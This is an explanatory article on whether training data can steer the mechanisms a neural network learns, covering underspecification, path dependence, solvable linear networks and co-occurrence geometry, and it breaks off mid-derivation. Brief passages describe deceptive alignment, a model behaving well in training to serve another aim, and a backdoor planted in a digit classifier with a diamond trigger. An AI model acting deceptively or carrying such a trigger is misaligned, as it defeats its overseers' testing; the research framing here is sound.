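# Whether the mechanisms a neural network learns can be controlled through its training data

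## What it means for a learned mechanism to converge or to be controlled

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples. Engineers choose its layout and the examples, but they do not write the steps that turn an input into an output. The network learns those steps during training, and researchers have to reverse-engineer them afterwards to find out what they are. A trained network's *mechanism* is the internal computation that produces a behaviour.

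Researchers disagree about what determines which mechanism a network learns. Some hold that the layout and the overall statistics of the data largely determine it, so most attempts to steer it have little lasting effect. Others hold that several mechanisms fit the same data and that small differences determine which one is learned, so a trainer who understands those differences can choose the mechanism. This matters for AI safety because two systems can give the same good answers in testing for quite different reasons, and the difference may show only later. Part of the disagreement is verbal, because "converge" and "control" each cover several claims, some of which can be true while others are false.

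### How training works

A network's behaviour depends on its *weights*, the numbers that set how strongly each of its simple units, or neurons, acts on the next. The *architecture* is the fixed plan of which units connect to which. Training starts from random weights. The network processes a small batch of examples, and a formula, the *loss*, scores how far its outputs lie from the wanted ones. Calculus gives the direction in which each weight would have to move to lower that score, and the program moves every weight a small step that way:

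*w* ← *w* − η∇*L*(*w*)

Here *w* stands for all the weights, *L* for the loss, ∇*L* for the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and η for the step size. *Gradient descent* repeats this step many thousands of times.

The starting weights are random, and so is the order in which the examples arrive. A single number, the *seed*, fixes both. Two runs that differ only in seed therefore share everything a trainer would normally write down in a recipe. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, treat a run as one map applied over and over to the starting weights, with a dose of randomness entering at each step. (Some of it comes from the hardware, which does not always do arithmetic in the same order.)

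Each step also depends on more than the current weights and batch. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (Sevetlidis and Pavlidis, 2026) surveys the influences that carry over from earlier steps: running averages of past gradients, the schedule on which examples appear, and the route the weights have taken so far. The route matters because training on batch A and then batch B can produce different weights than training on B and then A.

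Developers train large language models in stages. In *pretraining*, the network learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, across a very large body of text. *Midtraining* continues with a smaller, selected body of data. *Post-training* turns the result into an assistant or agent by fine-tuning on examples of the wanted behaviour and by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. At any stage, a trainer can make a *data intervention*, a deliberate change to the training data, by adding examples, removing them or giving some more weight.

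### Why a perfect score leaves the mechanism open

Suppose a trainer has ten thousand pictures, half of them red squares labelled "A" and half blue circles labelled "B". The trained classifier gets every picture right, including new pictures of the same two kinds. It may have learned to sort by colour, to sort by shape, to look for corners, or to use colour and fall back on shape when the colour is faint. All of these rules earn the same perfect score, so the loss does not push gradient descent from one to another. A red circle would distinguish the colour rule from the shape rule, because the first would label it "A" and the second "B", but the data contain no red circles.

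A red circle is an *out-of-distribution* input, one unlike those the network trained on. In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) uses almost the same example and reports that the network always ends up sorting by colour. The labels cannot explain this, since sorting by shape fits them equally well. It must come from the *inductive bias* of the training procedure, its tendency to arrive at some solutions more readily than others that fit just as well.

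The same looseness appears in working systems. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) examined vision, medical imaging, language and health-record models, and found that networks with equal scores on held-out data could behave very differently on stress tests even when only the random seed had changed. These differences matter because, if the training data had simply favoured a bad shortcut, every network should have taken it and all their scores should have dropped together.

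### Levels of sameness

So whether two runs "learned the same thing" depends on the level at which one compares them.

The strictest comparison is between weights, but it is nearly useless for separately trained networks. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, together with all their connections, leaves every output unchanged. A layer of 64 neurons can be ordered in more than 10<sup>89</sup> ways, so two runs could compute the same function with weights that look unrelated when compared one by one. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason that direct weight comparison can track changes within one run but fails across runs.

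*Representations* are one level up. They are the patterns of activations a network assigns to inputs, and how those patterns relate to one another. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out exactly how much representations can vary without changing the output of a two-layer linear network. The output of such a network is *W*₂*W*₁*x* and its hidden representation is *W*₁*x*. If *W*₁ is replaced by *QW*₁ and *W*₂ by *W*₂*Q*⁻¹, for any invertible matrix *Q*, the two changes cancel in the output, but the hidden representation can change completely. In one demonstration, they chose weights that made the hidden activations for a set of items trace the outline of an elephant, and the network still solved its task perfectly.

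Researchers usually compare representations using a table of how similarly a network represents each pair of inputs. Braun and colleagues show that almost any such table is possible if low loss is the only requirement. If the weights must also be as small as possible overall, only one table is possible, and the training data determine it. Requiring robustness to small errors in the weights also encourages task-specific representations, but requiring robustness to noisy inputs does not. Networks may therefore converge on similar tables because of some pressure besides the loss, and researchers who claim convergence should name that pressure.

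*Circuits* are sets of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable step of computation. They can differ even between networks that follow the same rule. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers (the architecture behind current language models) to judge strings of brackets. Transformers have attention heads, which draw information from other positions in the string. In many of the networks that learned to check for proper nesting, some heads' activity tracked the nesting. But these heads were of different types, and switching them off showed that some worked against the nesting rule.

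Networks can also differ in their *out-of-distribution behaviour*, which ordinary test scores do not measure because the test inputs resemble the training data. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues planted a backdoor in a classifier of house-number digits by adding training images that carried a small black diamond and the label "9". Comparing outputs on clean images did not reveal the change. Their own measure did, because it is computed from the weights and ignores rearrangements of them that leave the network's function unchanged. However, it requires a modified architecture, and they doubt that an equally good measure exists for standard networks.

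The broadest level is *dispositions*, which are tendencies to act in a certain way across many situations, such as a tendency to deceive or to accept correction. Safety researchers care most about this level, and it is the hardest to measure. Hubinger's talk is about an extreme case, a system that behaves well in training only because doing so serves some other aim. Its behaviour during training would not distinguish it from a system with good aims.

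Networks with identical weights match at every other level, but a match at any other level rarely guarantees a match at the rest. Braun and colleagues, for example, found networks with the same representations and different functions. A claim of *convergence*, the tendency of separate runs to end with the same structure, therefore has to specify a level, and evidence for convergence at one level may not establish it at another.

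### Path dependence and the claims inside it

Much of the discussion of these questions among safety researchers goes back to *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022), which defines path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour "to the details of the training process and training dynamics". If path dependence is high, small changes to the training procedure can alter how the final network generalises, and one has to reason about the order in which the network learned things. If it is low, one can ignore that order and predict how the network generalises from a static account, such as "the simplest solution that fits".

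Under this heading they group eight separate strands. Four of them matter most for the question of control:

- Variance across runs: how much final networks differ when only the seed differs.
- Sensitivity to early interventions: whether a little adversarial training, or a few special examples partway through, changes the end result.
- Survival of circuits: whether parts that form early are still doing their job at the end, or whether more efficient ones replace them.
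- Predictiveness of the half-trained model: whether an inspection midway shows how the finished network will turn out.

Hebbar and Hubinger hypothesize, "without proof", that these are correlated, and group them together on that basis. They say high path dependence would help anyone hoping to check or correct a network early, because what they find or fix would tend to last. It would also make consistency between laboratories harder to achieve, since a slightly different training recipe might produce a system with different dispositions.

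The correlation is doubtful on its face. Suppose every run built the same circuits in the same order and kept them all. The circuits would survive and the half-trained network would be an excellent guide to the finished one, which counts as high path dependence, but there would be no variance across runs, which counts as low. Hubinger acknowledges in his talk that this can happen, though he treats the high and low cases as separate worlds for the sake of argument. Hebbar and Hubinger likewise leave open whether more consistency over time goes with less consistency between runs.

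*Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning* (Kirk, 2023) instead counts a process as path-dependent only if its outcome varies with irrelevant details, which for supervised learning means the starting weights and the order of the data. Under that definition, if a trainer deliberately adds examples and gets a different network, the result is not evidence for or against path dependence.

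### Seeds and interventions are different questions

In the comments under Hebbar and Hubinger's post, one commenter was ready to bet on "basically no path dependence" in most current architectures, because results replicate. Another took the other side of the bet and pointed to a two-layer toy network, 500 neurons wide. The network learned one boundary between its classes when trained without a penalty on the size of its weights. When it was trained with the penalty for about 100 steps and then without it, it learned a different boundary, which was still there 5,000 steps later.

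The second commenter then argued that, in general, nearly all random starting points may lead to one end state, with perhaps one in a quadrillion leading elsewhere, while a simple nudge still reaches the rare outcome reliably. Selecting a one-in-a-quadrillion outcome takes about fifty bits. Nobody could find such an outcome by rerunning training with new seeds, but a hundred steps under a different penalty can supply that much selection. The first commenter replied that the two agreed about the facts and differed only over whether to call this path dependence.

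Convergence is about how much the learned mechanism varies between training runs when nobody intervenes, while control is about how far an intervention can change it. A mechanism can converge, be controllable, do both, or do neither.

| | A deliberate change has little effect | A deliberate change moves the result |
|---|---|---|
| **Seeds agree** | A late-forming circuit displaces whatever came before it (hypothetical) | The induction circuit forms in run after run, but reweighted data can delay or prevent it |
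| **Seeds differ** | The orientation of the hidden layer in a small-weight linear network | Bracket classifiers that split between counting and nesting, where reweighted data shift the split |

The late-forming circuit is one of the cases imagined in Hebbar and Hubinger's post. Early training seems to split into two branches, but a powerful component forms later and erases both. The case has to be hypothetical because nobody can try every intervention. When researchers fail to change what a network learns, they show only that the interventions tried so far did not work.

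The *induction circuit* is a set of attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict what followed it. Another commenter under the post noted that it appears at around the same point in training across a range of model sizes, and took this as evidence against path dependence. Its formation can be controlled despite this regularity. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) sped it up in a three-million-parameter language model by giving certain tokens more weight in training, and delayed or prevented it by giving those tokens less.

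The bracket task shows both variation between training runs and control through data. Its training strings fit two rules, "equal numbers of each bracket" and "properly nested". Li and colleagues found that, in networks of two or three layers, the random seed could affect which rule a network learned. Wang and Murfet changed the proportion of networks that learned each rule by changing which strings appeared more often in training.

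In the remaining case, the runs differ and the training data can't be used to control the difference. In the linear networks of Braun and colleagues, small weights and the training data determine how similar any two inputs look in the hidden layer, but not the layer's rotation. Something else, such as the starting weights, has to determine that. The rotation is harmless because it doesn't affect what the network does. But if a disposition also varied by chance and couldn't be controlled through data, that would be much worse than if either of the original views in the dispute were true.

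We therefore cannot tell from varying the seed alone whether a trainer can choose a mechanism. Runs with different seeds may all learn the same mechanism even though different training data might change it, or they may learn different mechanisms by chance, which gives the trainer no way to choose among them.

### Four tests of control

*Controllability* is the degree to which a trainer can produce a chosen structure predictably, durably and without unwanted side effects. Four tests make this definition specific enough to check against evidence.

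**Reach** is whether the intervention can produce the target at all. Wang and Murfet make this precise for small changes. They collect measurements of a network's structure in a list μ and the make-up of the training data in a list *h*, and write *d*μ = χ *dh*. The entries of the matrix χ are *susceptibilities*, which measure how much each structural property shifts when the share of some kind of example changes slightly. If no available *dh* gives the wanted *d*μ, no small reweighting of the existing examples will produce it. Larger changes, new examples or a different architecture might. In the bracket experiments, no one-layer network learned nesting, whatever its seed or settings, while deeper ones could.

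**Specificity** is whether the intervention changes only the target. The trainer with the red squares can force a shape rule by adding red circles with the label "B", but the network may respond by discarding colour altogether, which a later task may need. A test of specificity therefore has to check more than the behaviour the trainer set out to change, which means deciding beforehand what else to check.

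**Persistence** is whether the result outlasts the intervention. Hebbar and Hubinger describe a possibility in which the effect of a weak intervention decays almost completely, while a strong one moves the network into a different stable arrangement, where it stays. In that case, a half-strength intervention would have almost no lasting effect. The toy network's boundary survived 5,000 more steps of the same training on the same data, which is a mild test compared with switching from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

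**Predictability** is whether the trainer can say in advance what the intervention will do. An intervention that shifts the share of runs that learn nesting gives the trainer control over the odds of that outcome. That may be enough for someone who can train a hundred small networks and keep the good ones, but it is much less useful to a laboratory that can do only one full-size run.

Predictability also needs a baseline. Kwok and colleagues copied networks partway through training, slightly perturbed one copy, and trained both with the same randomness from then on. Early in training, changing a single weight was reliably enough to send the two copies to different solutions. This sensitivity faded quickly as training went on, and pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable. So if a trainer alters the early data and gets a network with different weights, a meaningless perturbation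 would have done the same. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis recommend pairing runs that share a seed and differ in one controlled respect, then comparing what the networks compute. For early interventions, one pair isn't enough, because the two runs would probably have diverged after any small change. The trainer needs many pairs, some of them given a dummy change of the same size, and a prediction written down before the runs begin.

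## The case that architecture and data statistics settle what is learned

If a network's architecture and the statistics of its data determine what it learns, then two laboratories that train similar networks on similar text should get nearly the same result whatever their random seeds, and changing a few documents should make almost no difference. In the best-known version of this view, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks with different architectures, objectives and even kinds of data are converging on one representation, a statistical model of the world that produced the data. The name refers to Plato's cave, with pictures and sentences as shadows of the same objects. According to the hypothesis, a network that models either well enough ends up modelling the objects.

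Huh and colleagues based the Platonic representation hypothesis on measurements of how similar different networks' representations are. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, however, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) find that similarity in which inputs are neighbours holds up far better under stricter measurement than similarity in overall geometry. Huh and colleagues also give reasons to expect convergence that apply well beyond their own data.

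### Three arguments for a shared endpoint

In the argument from tasks, every training example and every task is a constraint on the representation a network learns. A representation that works for a hundred tasks also works for any ten of them, but the reverse need not hold, so fewer representations work for the hundred. Modern networks train on more and more tasks at once, and predicting the next word of arbitrary text already amounts to a great many. The set of representations that satisfies all the constraints must therefore shrink, and networks that do well must learn one of those that remain.

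The argument from capacity rests on the assumption that some representation is best for a given objective. A small network may be unable to express it, so two small networks may learn different approximations. A larger network can express more functions, so it is more likely to be able to express the best representation. If the optimiser can also find that representation, large networks of different designs should all learn it.

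The argument from simplicity addresses a gap in the other two, which is that two networks can agree on every training example and still work differently inside. For example, a network with a million parameters might detect dogs differently from one with a billion. Huh and colleagues argue that deep networks favour simple fits to the data, even when the trainer adds no explicit penalty for complexity, and that larger networks favour them more strongly. If so, networks would move towards the same few simple solutions as they grew, instead of spreading out among the many complicated ones.

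The argument from tasks holds only if the tasks distinguish between solutions. A network trained on red squares and blue circles could classify them by colour or by shape, and ten thousand more examples of the same kind would not rule out either rule. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) states the condition more carefully, arguing from a theorem that convergence can occur if the tasks together span the structure underlying the data. The variety of tasks matters more than their number. Even if the tasks leave only a small set of solutions, those solutions may be quite different from one another.

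Adding more tasks also doesn't remove the freedom that Braun and colleagues found in the hidden layer of linear networks, because the changes they describe cancel out however many outputs the network has. A network large enough to express the best solution can also express more of the alternatives, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge this when they bring in simplicity. So, at least for representations, the case depends mostly on the argument from simplicity. That argument holds for Braun and colleagues' networks, where requiring the smallest possible weights left only one pattern of similarities. Whether it holds elsewhere depends on what "simple" means.

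### A network whose learning can be solved exactly

The view is much better supported for two-layer linear networks. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli derived the course of their training in closed form in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013), and applied the result to the learning of concepts in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018). A linear network can compute only what a single layer of weights could, but it learns nonlinearly, with some of the plateaus and sudden improvements of ordinary networks.

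In one example, the inputs are four items (canary, salmon, oak and rose) and the outputs are properties such as "can move", "can fly" and "has bark". The relevant statistics form a table of how strongly each property goes with each item. Singular value decomposition splits this table into components, or *modes*, each of which pairs a contrast among the items with a contrast among the properties. One mode separates the animals from the plants and pairs this contrast with the ability to move. Others separate the bird from the fish and the tree from the flower. Every mode has a strength *s*, and the animal–plant mode is stronger than the finer ones because it accounts for more of the table.

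Suppose the network carries a mode into its hidden layer through a weight *p* and out again through a weight *q*, so that it expresses the mode with strength *a* = *pq*. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the other weight and to the error that remains:

τ d*p*/d*t* = *q*(*s* − *pq*)  and  τ d*q*/d*t* = *p*(*s* − *pq*)

Here τ is a unit of time that depends on the step size. If the two weights start out equal they stay equal, and then *a* follows

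τ d*a*/d*t* = 2*a*(*s* − *a*)

Growth is slow at first, since each weight is tiny and holds the other back. It speeds up in the middle and stops when *a* reaches *s*. Solving the equation from a starting value *a*₀ gives the whole curve:

*a*(*t*) = *s*·e<sup>2*st*/τ</sup> / (e<sup>2*st*/τ</sup> − 1 + *s*/*a*₀)

The network reaches half the final strength at *t* = (τ/2*s*)·ln(*s*/*a*₀ − 1). With *a*₀ = 0.001, three modes of different strengths develop as follows. The last column gives the time for a network with only one layer of weights that starts near zero.

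| Strength *s* of the mode | Half strength, two layers | Share of final strength at 2τ, two layers | Half strength, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.33τ | 98% | 0.69τ |
| 1.5 | 2.44τ | 21% | 0.69τ |
| 1 | 3.45τ | 5% | 0.69τ |

The data therefore determine both what the two-layer network learns and in what order. Suppose a trainer edits the data so that the strongest correlation falls from 3 to 1.5. The learned correlation now reaches half strength at about 2.4τ instead of 1.33τ and levels off at 1.5 instead of 3, but the network still learns it, and does so before the one with strength 1. The edit would look like a removal only if training stopped early. At 2τ, the network would have learned nearly all of the original correlation but only a fifth of the weakened one.

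The seed affects when a mode is learned only through the logarithm of its starting value, *a*₀. The mode of strength 3 would arrive later than the mode of strength 1 only if it started from a value about 330,000 times smaller, which ordinary random weights will hardly ever produce. The architecture matters more, because every mode rises at the same relative speed in the one-layer network, so the ordering comes from the second layer. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) describes the general tendency behind this, which is that depth biases a linear network towards solutions built from few components. Saxe and colleagues report that if the hidden layer is only wide enough for *N* modes, the only stable end state keeps the *N* strongest.

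The formula assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated, that the steps are small, and that the starting weights line up so that the modes don't interfere. When Saxe and colleagues simulated linear networks from small random weights instead, the curves stayed reasonably close to the formula. A nonlinear network's curves on the same task did too, but Saxe and colleagues warned that this agreement probably depends on the problem.

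### From word counts to word vectors

Huh and colleagues also propose a table of statistics as the shared endpoint. They imagine a world of discrete events, which a camera or a writer records without losing or merging anything. They consider *contrastive* learning, in which a network learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random. In the ideal case, the similarity it assigns to two observations *i* and *j* equals their *pointwise mutual information*, log[*P*(*i*,*j*)/*P*(*i*)*P*(*j*)], plus a constant. Pointwise mutual information is positive when the two occur together more often than they would by chance, and negative when they do so less often. Since recording loses nothing, the pictures and the sentences have the same probabilities, so a network trained on the pictures and one trained on the sentences learn the same similarities.

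Real recordings of the world lose some information, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge. A belief in freedom of speech, for example, is hard to photograph. But when they arranged colours by how often the colours occur together in images, the result roughly matched the arrangement that language models learn from text. Both arrangements also resembled human colour perception.

A more exact result concerns word2vec, an older method that gives each word a vector by bringing together the vectors of words that appear near each other. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, replaced its loss with a close approximation and chose a convenient weighting of the word pairs. Training then amounts to fitting the products of the word vectors to this table:

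*M*\*(*i*,*j*) = [*P*(*i*,*j*) − *P*(*i*)*P*(*j*)] / ½[*P*(*i*,*j*) + *P*(*i*)*P*(*j*)]

The entry is 0 for two words that occur together as often as chance predicts, 1 for two that occur together three times as often as that, and −2 for two that never occur together. If each vector has *d* numbers, the network learns the *d* strongest components of *M*\*, one at a time, strongest first. Each component follows the same kind of S-shaped curve as in the linear network.

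After training on two billion tokens of Wikipedia, the approximate method solved 65.1% of a standard set of word analogies, compared with 68.0% for word2vec. Its three strongest components corresponded to biography, government and geography. Vectors calculated directly from *M*\*, without any training, scored 66.3%, so for these networks a calculation on the word counts can nearly replace the training run.

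The same experiment shows that the counts alone don't determine what is learned. Word2vec would learn pointwise mutual information if vector size were unlimited, yet vectors built from the best limited-size approximation to it scored only 8.4%. The logarithm goes to minus infinity for pairs that never occur together, so the approximation uses its limited capacity on rare pairs. Gradient descent never gets near that optimum in a realistic time. The data therefore determine the result only once the loss, vector size and training procedure have determined which summary of the data matters. In a related analysis, *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) finds that reweighting the loss makes the network learn all the components simultaneously, so the order of learning also depends on more than the data.

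Later work predicts the shapes that representations take. Language models arrange the months in a circle, and *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives this from the observation that how often two months occur together depends mainly on how far apart they are. If that held exactly, each row in a table of these co-occurrences would be the row above it shifted by one place. Tables of this kind always have sine and cosine waves as their components. The strongest pair completes one cycle per year, and plotting the sine against the cosine gives a circle. The same reasoning gives an open curve for historical years, and a two-dimensional version gives something like a map for American states. The predictions fit both word vectors and the internal activations of large language models.

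Others have extended the method to different kinds of structure:

- Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, generalised it to other symmetries. For the 24 major and minor chords in 371 Bach chorales, the predicted vectors matched the learned ones with an average cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 means that they point in the same direction.
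- Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, treated categories such as "a bird is an animal". If words that are closer in the tree of categories occur together more often, the strongest components first separate the large branches and then the smaller ones. They found the pattern in word2vec and in Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google.
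- *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) derives analogies such as "king − man + woman = queen" from the components of a co-occurrence table.

Nava and Wyart conclude that pairwise word counts are enough to produce a neat hierarchy inside a language model, so such a hierarchy need not be evidence of a mechanism specific to hierarchies.

### How much an edit to the data should matter

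Karkada and colleagues deleted every month–month entry from the Wikipedia co-occurrence table, removing all direct information about how months relate to one another. The months still formed a circle in the right order, in vectors of 1,000 numbers for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. Seasonal words had preserved it. "Ski" occurs more with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite, so the months' positions follow from how often they occur with other words. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not restore it.

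Their proof shows that how far an edit can rotate a component depends on the size of the edit divided by the gap in strength between that component and its neighbours. In their model, the gaps grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while the months always occupy only 12 × 12 entries, so the effect of the edit shrinks towards zero as the vocabulary grows.

Deleting the sentences that state a fact may therefore do very little to the network's representation of it. To remove the circle, a trainer would also have to change the statistics of skis, beaches and hurricanes. Small deletions have little effect in the linear network too. Deleting 1% of the examples that carry the correlation of strength 3 lowers it to about 2.97 and delays the point at which its mode reaches half strength by about 0.01τ. Lowering the correlation below 1, however, reverses the order in which the network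 learns the two modes, and lowering it to zero means the network never learns it.

The theory itself implies that a small edit can matter when two components have nearly the same strength, because it can then rotate them a long way. Nava and Wyart note that noise in real word counts mixes such components. In a linear network, a small edit can even change which mode the network learns. If the hidden layer has room for one mode and the data contain two, with strengths 1.01 and 1.00, weakening the first by 2% makes the network learn the second instead. The claim that small edits barely matter therefore holds for structure that is well separated in strength and spread widely through the data.

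Data statistics may also fail to settle what a network learns about anything that appears rarely in the data. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) divides a representation into a signal that all models share, a bias from the architecture and training procedure, and noise from seeing too few examples. Language models and text-embedding models agreed more about common words than about rare ones, consistent with noise that falls with the square root of a word's frequency, as it does in ordinary statistical estimates.

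### What the solved cases leave out

The exact results cover simple networks, where there is little dispute about what is learned. Suppose a linear network is trained on the earlier example of red squares and blue circles, with colour and shape as two equally strong inputs. The two always agree in the training data, so gradient descent always changes their weights by the same amount. If the weights start very small, colour and shape end up with equal influence, and the network gives a red circle a score halfway between the two labels instead of sorting it by one feature. An ordinary network can pick one feature, as in Hubinger's report that networks sort by colour, but the linear theory doesn't predict which. It also can't describe a choice between procedures, such as counting brackets and checking how they nest.

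The work on word statistics has a similar limit. It predicts that a network will arrange the months in a circle, but the network might use that circle in several ways to work out what comes five months after November, or not use it at all. Karkada and colleagues suggest two separate research programmes, one on how such geometry arises and one on how the network's parts use it, and their theory belongs to the first. Evidence that representations converge is therefore at most indirect evidence about circuits.

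Some critics accept the convergence but dispute the Platonic reading. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared architecture and data statistics, not to a common model of reality. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that similar geometry can't show what a representation is about, and that the evidence fits the weaker claim that networks trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. This objection is compatible with the view under discussion here, which needs only the weaker claim. But if shared text and designs cause the agreement, networks trained on different text or built differently may agree less, however capable they become.

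"Simplicity" is harder to define. If researchers call colour simpler than shape *because* networks tend to learn colour, then the claim that networks tend to learn the simpler rule can never turn out false. The linear theories avoid this problem because anyone can count the components of a solution before training starts. But even there, different measures of simplicity can give different results. According to Karkada and colleagues, stopping training early limits the number of components in word vectors but not the size of the weights, whereas the uniqueness result of Braun and colleagues depends on the size of the weights. It also isn't obvious how to apply either measure to two rules about brackets. Some candidate measures can be estimated without first knowing which rule the network learned, such as the local learning coefficient, which measures how tightly a solution constrains the weights.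 Until proponents commit to one measure, they can use simplicity to explain convergence after the fact but not to predict what networks will converge on.

### Determined by the data, and so adjustable through the data

Even if the data settle what a network learns, a trainer can still influence the result by choosing the data. The linear network is about as controllable as a network can be, because changes to its data have reach, specificity and predictability. The final strength of each mode equals the strength of the matching correlation, so any change in the correlation carries over fully to the trained network. In Wang and Murfet's terms, the susceptibility is exactly 1. Changing one correlation doesn't affect the other modes as long as the formula's assumptions hold, and the trainer can calculate the result beforehand.

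The linear network retains little of what it has learned once the data no longer support it. Suppose it has learned the mode of strength 3, and later data contain the same items without the correlation. The equation becomes τ d*a*/d*t* = −2*a*², and the mode loses half its strength in about 0.17τ, an eighth of the time it took to gain it. After 10τ its strength is about 0.05. If the correlation then came back, the network would reach half strength in 0.68τ instead of 1.33τ. The earlier data leave only this head start, and the end state depends entirely on the data that come last.

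If the same holds for a language model, whoever runs the final stage of training would have the most control, and any disposition would last only as long as later data supported it or at least didn't contradict it. The month experiment also suggests that filtering could fall short. If deception is like the seasons, with traces in novels, court reports and card games, deleting the documents that discuss it openly would leave most of the relevant statistics in place. However, the idea that a disposition behaves like a component of a word table is a guess, and none of the derivations above directly supports it.

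## The case that learned structure is contingent and can be steered

Researchers who think learned structure is contingent start from choices that the linear theories cannot describe, such as whether a network uses colour or shape, or whether it counts brackets or checks how they nest. They think these choices depend on details of training. In *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, Hebbar and Hubinger describe how the order of learning could matter, since a feature that the network learns early can "screen off" others that would have done the same job. They remain mostly agnostic about whether real training works like this.

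Wang and Murfet also think trainers can steer what a network learns, but their theory doesn't account for the order of learning. They treat training as a kind of statistical sampling and calculate which examples make one mechanism more probable than another. The two arguments for steering partly conflict, because the more the order of learning matters, the less one can trust their theory.

### How training could settle on one of several solutions

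Equal training loss allows a network to learn either the colour solution or the shape solution, but doesn't guarantee that it will keep the one it learns. If a path of low loss connects the two, further training could move the network along it, and even a slight bias towards simplicity would eventually bring every run to the same solution. Hebbar and Hubinger therefore suggest that networks may have "distinct stable ontologies", different ways of dividing up a task that each resist small disturbances. But they also say that low-loss paths between seemingly different solutions may be abundant when there are so many weights to vary, which casts doubt on this idea.

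Learning one feature early can also shrink the gradient for learning another. Suppose a classifier can predict the label from either colour or shape, and trains on the logistic loss, log(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>), where *z* is its score in favour of the correct label. Each example's gradient is scaled by 1/(1 + e<sup>*z*</sup>). At the start, *z* is about 0 and this factor is 0.5. If the network learns colour first, and colour alone raises *z* to 5, the factor falls to 0.0067, about 75 times smaller. Very little gradient then remains for learning shape, even though shape still predicts the label.

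*Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrates this with two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line can separate the classes, a small network learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. When the points are shifted slightly so that a straight line can separate them by a narrow margin, the network uses only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, a different optimiser, a different architecture and several standard remedies did not restore the curved boundary, but penalising the size of the network's outputs did. This small edit to the data changed what the network learned, unlike the deletion that left the circle of months intact.

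The accompanying theorem covers very wide networks, whose outputs are nearly linear in their weights. It shows that if two features overlap and one is stronger, strengthening it further reduces the network's final response to the weaker one. The theorem's loss has a single optimum, which gradient descent reaches from any starting point, so the order of learning doesn't affect the end state. Gradient starvation can therefore make a network very sensitive to its data without making it sensitive to its seed. For the seed to matter as well, the network would need more than one stable end state, with the starting weights determining which feature dominates.

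Some mechanisms consist of parts that are useless alone. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) breaks the induction circuit into five steps. A head in the first layer attends to the previous token and copies it into the current position's record. A head in the second layer then reads the right parts of these records, finds the position whose stored token matches the current one, and copies the token at that position to the output. These steps form three subcircuits, whose interaction produces the sudden improvement when the circuit forms.

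A simplified calculation shows why such circuits could depend on luck. Suppose a circuit has *k* parts, each of strength *p*, and contributes *p<sup>k</sup>* to the output. While the error is still large, the gradient on each part is proportional to *p*<sup>*k*−1</sup>, because the strengths of the other parts multiply its effect on the output. The table shows how long all the parts take to reach strength 1.

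| Parts | Starting strength 0.01 | Starting strength 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 99 | 49 |
| 5 | 333,333 | 41,666 |

Doubling the starting strength cuts the time a circuit takes to form by 15% if it has two parts, as in the linear network, and by 87.5% if it has five. A lucky start could therefore let a long circuit form before a rival circuit removes the gradient it needs. Without a rival, luck affects only when the circuit forms. The induction circuit has interdependent parts and still forms in run after run, so interdependence alone doesn't make the outcome contingent.

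### Simplicity as an amount of room

Wang and Murfet's programme begins with an imaginary training procedure. It draws weights at random from the initial distribution and gives each draw a probability proportional to e<sup>−*nL*(*w*)</sup>, where *L* is the average loss per example and *n* is the number of examples. The resulting distribution is the *Bayesian posterior*. Weights with high loss get almost no probability. Among solutions with equally low loss, those surrounded by more equally good weights get more probability.

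The *local learning coefficient*, λ, measures how quickly that room runs out. Take a solution *w*\* and let vol(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss lies within ε of its own. Then

λ = −lim<sub>ε→0</sub> log₂[vol(ε/2)/vol(ε)]

so halving the permitted error divides the volume by about 2<sup>λ</sup>. If the loss is *w*₁² + *w*₂², the permitted weights fill a disc of area πε, and halving ε halves the area, which gives λ = 1. In the two-layer linear network, a mode of strength *s* has a loss like (*pq* − *s*)². Here *p* can grow if *q* shrinks to match, so the permitted weights form a strip along a curve. Its width is proportional to √ε, and λ is only ½. A network with *d* weights, each of which the data pin down separately, has λ = *d*/2. Real networks can have much lower values because so many changes to their weights cancel out.

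This gives "simple" a definite meaning, and it leads to a formula for choosing between solutions. With *n* examples, most of the posterior near a solution comes from weights whose loss is within about 1/*n* of the best. Their volume is roughly proportional to *n*<sup>−λ</sup>, so the region as a whole has a probability proportional to e<sup>−*nL*</sup>·*n*<sup>−λ</sup>. For two solutions A and B, dividing one probability by the other and taking the natural logarithm gives

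log(odds of A over B) ≈ Δ*L*·*n* + Δλ·log *n*

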